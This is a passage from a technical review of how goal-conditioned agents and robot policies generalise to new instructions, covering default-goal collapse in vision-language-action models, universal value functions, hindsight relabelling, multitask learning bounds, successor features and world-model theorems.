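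In one test of LangForce, a real arm learned to put green, blue and yellow blocks in a box from 100 demonstrations of each, usually with several colours in view. It then had to put a red block in the box, which it had not been trained to do. The model with LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, the same model without it in 2, and π0.5 in 7. The scoring recorded only successes, so we cannot tell how often the arm took a familiar colour instead.

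### Training with many tasks per scene

Lian and colleagues regard training on ambiguous scenes as the more fundamental solution. If a lack of ambiguity causes the collapse, demonstrating many tasks in each scene should prevent it.

*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) adds 59 new tasks to unchanged LIBERO scenes. The robot policy π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. When the instruction changed only the destination, it failed in all 260 trials. On the new LIBERO-Goal tasks it succeeded in 30.0%, even though ten tasks already shared that scene in training. Other researchers had found that a similar model nearly always switched correctly between those ten trained tasks when told to. Training on several tasks in the same scene therefore seems to have taught these models to choose among familiar commands but not to follow new ones.

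Hou and Zhao then trained π0.5 on demonstrations of some of their new tasks. Training on one new task raised the model's success rate on that task from 3.75% to 90%. When they trained it on five new tasks and one original task, its success rate on the five new tasks was 28%. Adding the other 39 original tasks lowered that rate to 4%. When they trained it on 16 new tasks and no original ones, it succeeded 6.2% of the time on those 16, down from 26.2% before this training.

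They conclude that π0.5 has trouble learning many instructions for the same scene. But they adjusted only a small set of added weights, on a single graphics card, and each of these scores rests on at most 80 trials. The model also failed at tasks it had just practised, which suggests too little training as much as poor generalisation. The two models that had also kept all 40 original tasks scored 22.8% and 20.4% on the full set of 59 new tasks, about the same as before.

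Guo and colleagues trained more thoroughly. Their RoboFollow benchmark has 75 training tasks in only six groups of shared scenes, with 50 demonstrations of each task, and an ambiguity of 3.78 bits. It scores intent (whether the robot chose the right object, route or action at each stage) separately from execution. These are π0.5's intent scores:

| Type of instruction | Trained tasks | Old instruction, objects swapped | New instruction, old layout | New instruction, new layout |
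|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% |
| Object properties | 100.0% | 77.5% | 32.4% | 34.2% |
| Route and orientation | 85.0% | 66.9% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Simple logic | 84.1% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 22.9% |

High ambiguity did make the instructions necessary. With a blank instruction, π0.5 completed only 6.3% of the trained spatial tasks, about what guessing would give in a scene shared by 16 tasks. But the third column of scores covers new goals in a known world, where the model usually chose wrongly in three of the four groups, even though the new instructions only recombined attributes from training. Intent scores also give credit for partly correct attempts, and π0.5 completed no tasks under the new route-and-orientation instructions.

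Execution scores were close to intent scores, so motor skill was not the main problem. In a separate experiment on the 16 object-property tasks, increasing the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task raised the intent score on new instructions only from 33.5% to 37.8%. Using five wordings per task instead of one left the intent score at about 32%. The results show that 75 tasks in a few scenes were too few, or too alike, but they don't show how many would be enough, because the team did not try more layouts in training.

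Neither remedy closed the gap. On the same 16 tasks, mild guidance (ω = 1.2) lowered π0.5's intent score from 93.6% to 55.9% on trained tasks and from 37.8% to 31.2% on new instructions. Guo and colleagues suggest that in an ambiguous scene, the action the policy predicts without an instruction is a guess among many tasks, so guidance mostly amplifies noise. LangForce scored 18.6% on new instructions, compared with 31.1% for a similar model without it.

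A few demonstrations of the new task can help much more. Fang and colleagues gave a real robot 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and varied the number for the alternatives. Across the four alternative tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations, 8 with one demonstration of each task, and 22 with two. Guidance raised these to 8, 20 and 30. In a scene with three tasks demonstrated 20, 2 and 2 times, the ambiguity is about 0.8 bits, half of what three equally common tasks would give. However, some of the improvement must come from practice at the movements, and the alternative tasks are no longer held-out goals once they have been demonstrated.

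### When the instruction calls up an old task

RoboFollow's scores do not record what the robot did when it chose wrongly, but *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classified the robot's behaviour in 381 trials where π0.5 was given an altered instruction or scene. In 69% of trials, the robot repeated the scene's old task, did another task from training, or combined familiar movements. In 27% it followed the change at least approximately, and in 4% it did nothing coherent. These familiar behaviours made up 87% of trials after excluding two kinds of change for which the old behaviour could still be correct.

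In LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 often switched to a different trained task. For example, when told to put a plate on the cabinet, it could put the bowl there, as it had in training. This is still default-goal collapse, but the instruction helped select the default. Chen and colleagues compare this behavior to a lookup, in which the model finds the training instruction most like the new one and carries out the movements that went with it, using its cameras only to adjust them.

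The ambiguity bound does not rule this out. In LIBERO-Goal, the scene leaves the task uncertain, but each instruction calls for nearly the same movement every time because the objects' positions hardly change between demonstrations. A policy can therefore fit the demonstrations without learning to find the object the instruction names.

Zhang and colleagues separated the two habits by asking for a different object in an unchanged scene. OpenVLA-OFT went to where the scene's old target stood. π0, and usually π0.5, went to where the newly named object had stood in its own training scene. This complicates the biased score in LIBERO-CF. If the old target stands where the newly named object stood in training, a robot that goes to that place for the new object will pick up the old target, and the scorer will count this as a return to the old task.

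They then traced how the instruction reaches π0.5's actions. One route passes through the parts of the network that represent the image and helps locate the named object. The other goes directly from the words to the action. When they swapped the objects' positions, π0.5 reached the named object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, because the object was still in its usual place.

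Ordinary guidance, which exaggerates the whole instruction, strengthens both the instruction's route through the image and its direct route. In one test, it cut the number of trials in which π0.5 reached a relocated can of soup from 21 of 50 to 5, mostly because the arm went to the can's old location instead. Zhang and colleagues amplified the route through the image and suppressed the direct one. This raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% when objects in LIBERO-Object had swapped places, and lowered it only from 96.7% to 95.2% on the ordinary LIBERO tasks. On LIBERO-CF's new instructions, however, success was 18.2%, hardly better than with ordinary guidance.

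Chen and colleagues tried to keep policies from tying each instruction to one movement by training them on the same instruction in scenes that needed different movements. In simulation, they mirrored the training scenes, replayed the mirrored movements and kept the ones that worked. π0.5's average success rate rose from 36% to 59% when objects had swapped places, but only from 21% to 28% when the instructions had changed. Learning to find a familiar target in a new place therefore did not help much with new goals.

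One real-robot experiment used 400 demonstrations in every condition. When all 400 came from one layout, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. When they were spread over four layouts, it succeeded in 30, and in 35 when each training update also included matched examples from different layouts. Varying the layout helped far more here than repeating it, but the robot had to be able to see the differences. In one suite of simulated tasks, mirroring scenes from front to back left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

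The benefit was also limited to what the new data varied. In LIBERO-Spatial, Chen and colleagues moved the destinations. When they later asked for a new destination, the robot wrongly used the old one in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29. But every training instruction in that suite still named the bowl, and the robot still picked up the bowl when they asked for a different object.

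## Value functions that take the goal as an input

The oldest line of work on goal-conditioned agents uses positions and pictures as goals. Its agents learn values by trial and error, then take the action with the highest value for the commanded goal. When goals are positions on a map, researchers can measure how far a new goal lies from the training goals, so they can vary the number and spread of training goals separately. With language instructions, it is hard to say how far apart two goals are, such as "put the plate on the cabinet" and "put the bowl on the cabinet".

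### From one table per goal to one network

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, studied agents whose goal keeps changing. Her approach is based on the fact that an agent can learn about every goal from a single step, including goals it isn't pursuing. For example, someone who passes the library on the way to the station has learned part of the route to the library.

Let Q_g(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. After moving from s to a new state s′, the agent updates this value for every goal:

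Q_g(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q_g(s, a) + η [r_g(s, a) + γ max_b Q_g(s′, b)]

The bracket adds the reward for this step to γ times the best value available from the next state. The learning rate η sets how far the old estimate moves towards that sum. The update is valid whichever goal the agent was pursuing, because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not how those actions change the state. This is off-policy learning, which means learning about one way of behaving from experience gathered with another.

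Kaelbling's agent kept a separate table of values for each goal. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) applied a similar idea to a mobile robot with many sensors. The robot runs many small learners called demons. Each demon estimates one quantity, such as the reward for reaching a particular goal, and all of them learn at once from the same stream of experience. But each demon has its own weights, which start at zero, so a new one gains nothing from what the others have learned about their goals.

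Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced the separate learners with a single function V(s, g) that accepts any goal in a suitable format. Their preferred design has two streams. One network, φ, turns the state into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and another network, ψ, does the same for the goal. The value is the dot product of the two lists:

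V(s, g) = φ(s) · ψ(g) = φ₁(s)ψ₁(g) + … + φₙ(s)ψₙ(g)

Suppose each list has two numbers that roughly stand for closeness to a left room and a right room. A state in the left room might have the embedding (0.9, 0.3). From that state, a goal in the left room with the embedding (0.9, 0.1) has a value of 0.84, and a goal in the right room with the embedding (0.1, 0.9) has a value of 0.36.

Schaul and colleagues trained the two networks in two stages:

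1. They wrote the known values in a table with one row per state and one column per training goal. They then found a short list of numbers for each row and each column such that the dot products approximately reproduced the table. This is matrix factorisation, and it ignores what the states and goals look like.
2. They trained φ to produce each row's list from a description of the state, and ψ to produce each column's list from a description of the goal.

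Training in stages was about ten times faster than training both networks directly on the values. The first stage can fill gaps only in columns that already have some entries. A held-out goal has no column, so any success on it depends on the goal network ψ.

### Goals between and beyond the training goals

Schaul and colleagues measured policy quality, which is 100% for an agent that acts optimally and 0% for one that moves at random. In one experiment, the world was a single 7×7 room with deadly lava, and each goal was a picture of the room with the agent in the desired place. They trained on a random half of the possible goals, at most about two dozen, and found that the learned values were still useful for the other half.

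A second experiment used a maze of four rooms, with all the training goals in three rooms and all the test goals in the fourth. Policy quality on the test goals was only 24% (± 8 points). Even this result depended on including the fourth room's positions in the training data as states, though never as goals, and on letting φ and ψ share their first layers, so that what φ learned about those positions could carry over to ψ.

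When a random half of the goals in the single room is used for training, most held-out goals are close to a training goal. Nearby goals have similar descriptions and similar values, so a smooth function that fits the training goals will be roughly right between them. In the fourth room, no training goal constrains ψ's output. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, also attribute this kind of generalisation to the network's ability to interpolate. Successor features provide another way to generalise, which relies on structure that the tasks share.

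*Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (Arora, 2024) reports much better results in a fourth room. Its agent chooses among reusable skills, and its networks cover the skills as well as the states, goals and actions. After training on 25 goals in three rooms, the agent reached unseen goals in the fourth in nearly the fewest possible steps, while the ordinary design took longer. However, the comparison covers only three unseen goals, with ten episodes each. The ordinary design also did poorly on goals it had trained on, so its worse results in the fourth room were not purely a failure to extrapolate.

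Schaul and colleagues also trained networks on values that a Horde had learned from experience. With 12 training goals, the prediction error was 0.4 on 25 unseen goals and 0.6 on the training goals. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where each goal was to eat a particular pellet, they trained on 29 pellets, and the predicted values for five others looked similar to those from a larger Horde. These tests suggest that a few dozen goals can be enough to predict values across a familiar screen or maze, but they did not measure how well an agent would act on them.

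### How a new goal can turn into an old one

The dot product shows how default-goal collapse could arise. To choose actions, the agent needs a value that also depends on the action, φ(s, a) · ψ(g), and it picks the action with the highest value. If ψ gives a new goal the same embedding as an old one, or a positive multiple of it, the actions rank in the same order for both goals, so the agent behaves as if someone had commanded the old goal.

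Averaging two old goals can also go wrong. For example, a network might be trained in a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 10, with only the two end cells as goals. The value is 1 one step from the goal, and each further step multiplies it by 0.9. If the agent is then told to reach cell 5, and ψ places that goal exactly halfway between the two training goals, the values for cell 5 are the averages of the values for the two ends. These averages are 0.66 at cell 5 and 0.72 at cells 1 and 9, so the agent walks away from cell 5 and towards one of the ends.

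A real network might not place the new goal halfway. Training goals at cells 3 and 7 would help ψ learn how the embedding changes along the corridor. Even if the network still averaged the two nearest training goals, the agent would end up closer to cell 5. More goals within the same range can therefore improve the embedding and reduce the error when the agent pursues a neighbouring goal instead.

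Policy quality counts only rewards at the commanded goal, so the fourth-room result does not show whether the agent went to a familiar goal in another room or got stuck.

### Relabelling failures as successes

Training on more goals normally takes more experience. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to train on more goals without collecting more experience. After an episode, the method stores each step again, with the original goal replaced by something the agent actually reached.

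One of their test problems is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. An action flips one bit, and the goal is a target pattern. The reward is −1 for every step that does not produce the target and 0 for one that does. Suppose there are three bits, the agent starts at 000 and the command is 110:

| Step | Before | Bit flipped | After | Reward if the goal is 110 | Reward if the goal is 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
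| 1 | 000 | third | 001 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 001 | first | 101 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 101 | second | 111 | −1 | 0 |

Under the original goal, every step of the episode fails. If the episode is relabelled with the goal 111, the agent can learn that flipping the second bit of 101 reaches that goal, and later updates can pass the value of that step back to the earlier ones. The agent can also reuse step 1 with the goal 001, and steps 1 and 2 with the goal 101, so one failed attempt provides practice at three other goals. Relabelling also makes the goal input necessary, because the third step earns −1 under the original goal and 0 under 111, and a network that ignored the goal could not predict both.

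A standard learning algorithm solved this problem only up to 13 bits, but with relabelling it solved the 50-bit version. Fifty bits give about 10¹⁵ possible targets, far more than any agent could visit in training, so almost every target it reached must have been new. This problem favours generalisation because one rule (flip the bits that differ from the target) covers every goal, and the training targets were drawn at random from the whole space.

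The team also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects to target positions. The arm learned best when each step was replayed with four or eight goals that it had reached later in the same episode. Goals picked at random from all of its past experience worked worst. Replaying each step with more than eight goals also hurt learning, because it left too little data with the goals the arm had actually been pursuing.

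The arm learned faster with many target positions than with one, even if only one mattered. At first, the team could train it to lift a box to targets in the air only by starting half of the training episodes from a recorded state with the box already in its grip. They later found that it could learn without this help if some of the targets were on the table.

However, relabelling can only supply goals that the agent has reached. If the agent never enters the fourth room, none of the relabelled goals will be there. Relabelling therefore makes it easy to add more goals, but their variety is limited by how far the agent explores.

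### Two experiments that count goals

In *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning*, Veeriah, Oh and Singh (2018) applied Kaelbling's update to a network that takes images as input. Their world had two rooms, a door that opened with a switch, and a block that the agent could push. Each goal was a picture of the whole world, and the agent achieved it only by making the world match the picture exactly. At each step, the network learned from 32 stored moves, each paired with 16 goals.

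The team held out a random 20% of the 5,732 goals, which left about 4,600 for training. After training, the agent reached about 60% of the held-out goals. A baseline that learned only about the goal it was pursuing reached essentially none of them, but it also struggled with goals it had trained on, so its result is weak evidence about generalisation.

The agent missed 40% of the held-out goals. In a separate run with no goals held out, it mastered every goal in about 3 million steps, so the missed goals were achievable and the network was large enough to represent them. The team chose the held-out goals at random, so most of them must have closely resembled some training goals. Even so, training on thousands of goals was not enough for the agent to succeed reliably on new ones.

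The team counted a goal as missed if the agent did not match the picture within 200 steps, so in some of the failures the agent may have gone to a neighbouring training goal instead.

In *Goal-directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Active Inference*, Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues (2022) needed far fewer goals. They trained a simulated robot to drive around an obstacle and stop at a commanded point on a line, using demonstrations with 25, 13, 7 or 4 different stopping points. Their model learns to predict the robot's movements together with the goal they lead to, then searches for a plan whose predicted goal matches the command, so it is not a plain goal-conditioned policy. They trained five networks on each set of demonstrations and tested every network on ten untrained points from the same stretch of line. The error was stable with seven or more training points, but not with four.

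The experiment varied the number of goals while their spread stayed nearly the same, so it shows how densely the training goals had to cover this line, but not what would happen beyond its ends. The average distance from the commanded point is also a weak test for collapse. If the training points were evenly spaced, a robot that always stopped at the nearest one would have a typical error of about 10% of the line's length with four points, 5% with seven and 1% with 25. In a related experiment with 25 stopping points, the robot's error on new points was 3.3%. That is accurate, but it does not show that the robot distinguished a new point from its nearest trained neighbour.

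The seven points on the line and the 4,600 pictures apply to very different goal spaces. One number specifies a point on a line, and a small error still counts as a near success. A picture in the two-room world specifies where the agent is, where the block is and whether the door is open, and every detail has to match. The number of goals needed for a given density also grows quickly with each added dimension. With the same spacing, seven points along a line become 49 in a square grid and 343 in a cube.

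### One output for every goal

Matthews and colleagues adapted Kaelbling's idea to avoid relabelling every step with all 512 goals in their version of Craftax, which would be very slow. Their method, Learning Everything all at Once (LEO), uses a network that takes only the state as input and outputs a value for every combination of goal and action. A single pass through the network updates the values for all 512 goals, and the command only selects which row of outputs to use. LEO trained 264 times faster than relabelling with every goal, but 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time.

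On average, LEO did better in the full game than networks that take the goal as an input, but it often did worse on easy goals. A goal-input network can devote all of its computation to the goal it is given, whereas LEO has to compute values for all 512. The team therefore also trained the two kinds of network side by side. In one version, the agent chose its actions using a weighted average of their values, with 30% of the weight on LEO. For the goal of collecting a piece of coal, LEO learned a rough method early on, which gave the goal-input network successful examples to learn from. The goal-input network then became better than LEO at this task, which it had never learned when trained alone.

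The team also varied the number of goals. As the number grew, average success fell steadily for a goal-input agent that learned only from commanded goals, while LEO's levelled off beyond about 150 goals. A larger set improved performance on some individual goals, such as making a stone pickaxe, probably because other goals were steps towards it. The team held out no goals, so these scores measure only how many goals an agent can learn.

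The figure of 512 also overstates how many goals the agents mastered. After a billion steps, the combined agent collected one piece of coal in 57% of attempts, held three pieces in 7% and held five in almost none. Many of the harder goals, such as collecting several rubies, had a success rate of zero.

LEO has no output for a new goal, so the designers have to substitute a goal from its list. Where goals are positions, they can use the nearest one. Matthews and colleagues did this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. They laid a grid over the floor and sent the robot to the grid point nearest its target. The substitution does no harm if the grid is finer than the error the task allows. For a goal such as crafting an unlisted tool, there may be no acceptable substitute. The designers would then have to add an output and train it, and the goal would no longer be held out from training.

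A goal-input network will produce values for any goal in the right format, but its output doesn't show when those values are wrong. Whether they can be right depends on how the goal is described. Coordinates and pictures show which goals resemble each other, so training on one can help with another. If the input is only an index from 1 to 512, a 513th goal is as new to this network as to LEO, because the number contains no information about what the agent should do.

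## Tasks with a shared linear structure, where the number needed can be proved

The numbers of training goals reported for robots and mazes don't transfer from one setting to another. Theorists can prove how many tasks are enough, but only by assuming that the tasks share a simple structure. The best-studied assumption is that every task is a different weighted sum of the same few features. The number needed then depends mainly on how many features there are and whether the training tasks use all of them.

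### One feature map, many heads

Suppose each task is to predict how one viewer will rate films. Each film comes as a list x of d = 1,000 measurements, but only k = 5 features of it matter, such as its pace, humour and music. Viewers differ only in how much they care about each feature. The rating that viewer t gives is

y = w_t · h(x) + noise

The feature map h turns the 1,000 measurements into five numbers and is the same for every viewer. Each viewer has their own head w_t, a list of five weights. The dot product of these weights and the five numbers has the same form as the one Schaul and colleagues used for goals, with the head in place of the goal's embedding.

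The learner first fits h and all the heads to examples from T training tasks. It then freezes h and fits a new head to a few examples of the new task, so this is not zero-shot transfer. With h known, it has to find five weights instead of 1,000.

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, assume that nature draws all tasks, old and new, at random from one source. In simplified form, their bound is

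average excess error on a new task ≤ A/√T + B/√n + √(8 ln(4/δ) / T)

The excess error is how much worse the learner does than the best possible features and heads would, on a scale from 0 to 1. T is the number of training tasks, n the number of examples per task, and δ the probability that the bound fails. A and B grow with the variety of feature maps and heads the learner can choose from.

With δ = 0.05, the last term exceeds 1 for fewer than 36 tasks, which makes the bound useless. The term falls to 0.05 at about 14,000 tasks. These numbers are enough even in the worst case, so a real learner may need far fewer. The bound also covers only average performance on new tasks, so a learner can satisfy it and still fail completely on a rare kind of task.

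More examples per task shrink only the middle term. Maurer and colleagues gave a case where the dependence on T is unavoidable, because a small random sample of tasks can be unrepresentative no matter how well the learner knows each one.

### Using every direction

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, replaced the random draw with a condition on which tasks are in the training set. For linear feature maps, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that

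expected excess error ≲ kd / (c n₁ T) + k / n₂

as a multiple of the noise variance. Here n₁ is the number of examples of each training task and n₂ the number for the new task. The constant c is smaller if the training inputs cover the new task's inputs poorly, for example if the new viewer watches a different kind of film.

With 100 training viewers, 10,000 ratings from each, 100 ratings from the new viewer and c = 1, the bound is 0.005 + 0.05 = 0.055. Learning the new viewer's taste from scratch gives d/n₂ = 10. T appears only in the product n₁T, so 50 viewers with 20,000 ratings each give the same bound as 100 with 10,000 each. Once the training tasks meet the condition, more tasks help only by adding data.

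The condition concerns the matrix W whose columns are the heads of the training tasks. Its smallest singular value, σ_k(W), measures how much the tasks use the direction they use least:

σ_k(W)² = the minimum, over all directions u of length 1, of Σ_t (w_t · u)²

If every head has length 1, this is at most T/k, and it reaches T/k when the tasks use all k directions equally. Du and colleagues require it to be at least a fixed fraction of T/k.

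Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, generalised the condition to other kinds of heads. They compare two errors that a learned feature map can cause, the average over the training tasks and the worst over all possible new tasks. The training tasks have diversity ν if, apart from a small allowance,

worst error on a new task ≤ average error on the training tasks / ν

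Their bound for a new task with m examples is then roughly

excess error ≲ (1/ν) √((C(H) + T·C(F)) / (nT)) + √(C(F) / m)

where C(H) and C(F) measure the complexity of the feature maps and the heads. For linear heads, ν is proportional to σ_k(W)²/T. The table gives both quantities for four groups of training viewers, all with heads of length 1. In the first two groups, the viewers' other tastes are spread evenly over the remaining four features.

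| Training viewers | σ_k(W)² | σ_k(W)²/T |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 who ignore music | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 who care slightly about music (weight 0.1) | 10 | 0.01 |
| 5 who each care about a different feature | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000, with 200 for each feature | 200 | 0.2 |

The learner can't learn anything about music from the first group. Every viewer in it gives music a weight of zero, so any guess at the music feature fits their ratings equally well. The learned features therefore don't help with a new viewer who cares only about music, and adding another million viewers like the first thousand would not change that. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026), a follow-up on dynamical systems, reaches the same conclusion about any shared direction that no training task uses.

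Five viewers can be enough if each cares about a different feature. The learner can then find each feature from one viewer's ratings and describe any other viewer as a weighted sum of the five. With the same number of ratings per viewer, these five give a smaller bound on the error than the 1,000 who care slightly about music.

*Sample Efficient Subspace-based Representations for Nonlinear Meta-Learning* (2021) notes that recovering k dimensions takes at least k tasks, so fewer than five tasks cannot work in general. Du and colleagues' theorem requires at least 2k tasks, which is ten here. All of these results also require many examples of each training task.

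An agent that receives a new goal as a command has no examples to fit a head to, so it has to work out the head from the command. If the command is a list of p numbers and the head depends linearly on them, p training goals with linearly independent commands are enough to determine the rule that maps commands to heads. If the command is only an index into a list of goals, p is the length of the list, so the agent has to train on every goal. For commands that are sentences, nobody knows what p would be, and the rule is unlikely to be linear.

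### Reusing old policies for a new goal

The simplest case is a command that is itself the list of weights. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of known features of that step:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The features φ might record whether the agent has just picked up food or water, and the goal w gives the value of each. Changing the goal changes w and leaves the world alone. Each policy π then has successor features ψ^π(s, a), the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The value of that policy for any goal is

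Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

Here ψ describes a policy's future, whereas in Schaul and colleagues' design it describes a goal. A policy expected to collect 5 units of food and 1 of water is worth 5.5 under the weights (1, 0.5) and −4 under (−1, 1). Given a new goal, the agent can therefore evaluate every policy it has learned without further experience.

It then uses generalised policy improvement. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value under any of its old policies. Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as the best old policy, apart from errors in the estimated values. It can be better, because the agent may switch between old policies from one state to the next.

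In the earlier corridor example, with cells 0 to 10, suppose an agent has trained only on reaching the two ends. Each cell has one feature for entering it, and the agent is then told to reach cell 5. From cell 2, running right enters cell 5 on the third step, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81, while running left never reaches it. The agent therefore goes right, and from cell 8 it goes left. An agent that averaged its values for the two ends would have walked away from cell 5.

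This works because the old policies happen to pass through the new goal. If the goal were at the end of a two-cell side passage off cell 5, neither policy would enter it. Every action in the corridor would have a value of zero, so the agent would have no basis for choosing between them. The designers also need to have included a feature for the goal's cell, because they could not specify the new goal with features for only the two ends.

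### The distance to the nearest old goal

Barreto and colleagues also bounded how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy for the new goal w:

loss ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)) × (φ_max × min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε)

Here γ is the discount, φ_max is the largest length of the feature list, w_j is the j-th training goal and ε is the largest error in the estimated values. The bound on the loss therefore grows with the distance from the new goal to the nearest trained one. With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1, exact values and a distance of 0.1, the loss is at most (2 / 0.1) × 0.1 = 2.

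How useful this bound is depends on the task. If the agent can receive a reward of up to 1 at every step, its total can reach 10, and a loss of 2 is a fifth of that. If the goal gives a reward of 1 only once, on arrival, the agent cannot lose more than 1, so the bound is uninformative. In the corridor, the weights for cell 5 are √2 away from those for either end, which gives a bound of about 28. The agent still takes the shortest route, so being close to an old goal is sufficient for success but not necessary.

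The bound also gives a way to choose training goals. If every possible goal is within 0.1 of a training goal, the guarantee applies to all goals. Five training goals are enough for a single weight between 0 and 1, but a regular grid for five weights needs about 249,000.

With five features, therefore, one theory requires as few as five training tasks and the other about a quarter of a million. The film predictor can combine its predictions for five known viewers into one for a sixth because its predictions are linear in the weights. The best behaviour is not linear in the goal, so an agent cannot combine old policies in this way. Generalised policy improvement chooses among the old policies instead, but it can only build on what they already do. An agent that could plan from scratch would not need to have trained on goals near the new one.

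In one of Barreto and colleagues' experiments, a simulated arm trained on four of 12 target positions, and its performance on the other eight improved as it trained. Its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so they already included the eight that its policies had not been trained to reach. Each goal was a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which put every untrained goal at a distance of √2 from every trained one. The nearest-goal bound therefore explains little of the agent's success.

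In another experiment, the values of three kinds of object changed 250 times, and each change made a new task. The agent earned more than twice as much reward as one that reused old policies by an earlier method. However, it kept learning during each new task, so the result reflects both transfer from earlier tasks and practice on the new one.

Later work relaxed the assumptions. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to goals that the features cannot express exactly. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) also allows the world to change. Its bound has separate terms for the distances between the old and new goals and between the old and new worlds, plus two for errors in the successor features.

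An agent that uses this method always reuses familiar behaviour, but it judges that behaviour by the new goal. An old route it repeats may therefore be the best way to do what it was told. By contrast, a robot that fetches the soup when told to fetch the milk repeats an old route that is worth nothing under the new command.

### Versions for agents that explore

Unlike the film predictor, which is given its examples, a reinforcement learner has to find them by acting. *Provable Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that learning shared features from several tasks together takes less experience than learning each task alone. The features can also help with a new task, under certain assumptions about how it relates to the old ones.

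*Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explicitly assumes that the new task lies in the linear span of the training tasks. In the worst case, this assumption is not enough if the learner sees only the states it reaches by acting. The learner must also be able to sample the result of any action in any state, which a simulator may allow but the real world seldom does. A stronger assumption about which states the learner can reach removes this requirement.

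*Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers tasks in the same world that differ only in their rewards. Its agent first learns to explore without rewards, then recovers the structure that the tasks' rewards share and uses it to compute near-optimal policies.

An experiment with deep networks fits the idea that tasks should vary in the respects that will matter later. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), agents trained on tasks that varied in one respect at a time: the layout, the objects or how subtasks depended on one another. As the number of variants grew, the gap in performance on held-out variants shrank towards zero. The held-out variants always differed in the same respect as the training variants, so the result does not extend to kinds of variation absent from training.

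### What success at many goals implies

To plan for a new goal, an agent has to know how its world responds to actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent must have learned this if it does well at enough goals that take several steps.

Their world has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. P is the fixed probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A goal is a logical formula that lists things to achieve in order, possibly with alternatives joined by "or", and its depth n is the length of the longest list. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Someone who can only query the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

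|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the true value for goals of depth 51 and within about 0.03 for depth 501.

The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of attempts. Before trying it ten times, the agent must press one of two buttons to bet that the door will open either at most k times or more than k times. A good agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 6 and switches to "at most k" at k = 7. We can infer from this switch that the door opens about 70% of the time, even if nobody else has ever tried it.

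The theorem is stated for all goals up to depth n, but its proof needs only n simple bets for each possible transition. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, puts the total for a whole world on the order of n × (number of actions) × (number of states)². For a world with 20 states and five actions, bets of depth 50 would come to about 100,000 goals. The number of goals needed grows with the size of the world, but a small, well-chosen part of the goal space is enough.

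The depth of the goals matters as well as their number. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal at every goal that concerns only the next step without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities, so adding more one-step goals does not help.

They tested the idea in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Nayebi proved a version that requires only good average performance and allows agents that choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to worlds the agent sees only in part.

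*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the original assumption is very strong. It considers agents that always act the same way in a given state under a given goal. If such an agent is not optimal, then for any limit below 1, some sufficiently deep goal will push its failure rate above that limit. For example, a goal might repeat the agent's weakest step 100 times. If each repetition succeeds 99% as often as it could, the agent achieves the whole goal only 37% as often as it could. The paper therefore tests the agent's knowledge one transition at a time, so an agent can count as knowing one part of its environment even if it does not know another.

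These theorems suggest that a limited set of training goals could give an agent enough knowledge to plan for any goal. However, Richens and colleagues note that they proved only that the agent has this knowledge, not that it uses it to plan. Their theorem also assumes that the agent understands the formula it receives. A robot told to fetch the milk could predict perfectly what happens when it reaches for the milk and still fetch the soup. Similarly, in Jiang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 encoded the commanded object but reached for another.

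Richens and colleagues show that adapting to changes in the world requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals does, including knowledge of which variables cause which.

### What changes with deep networks

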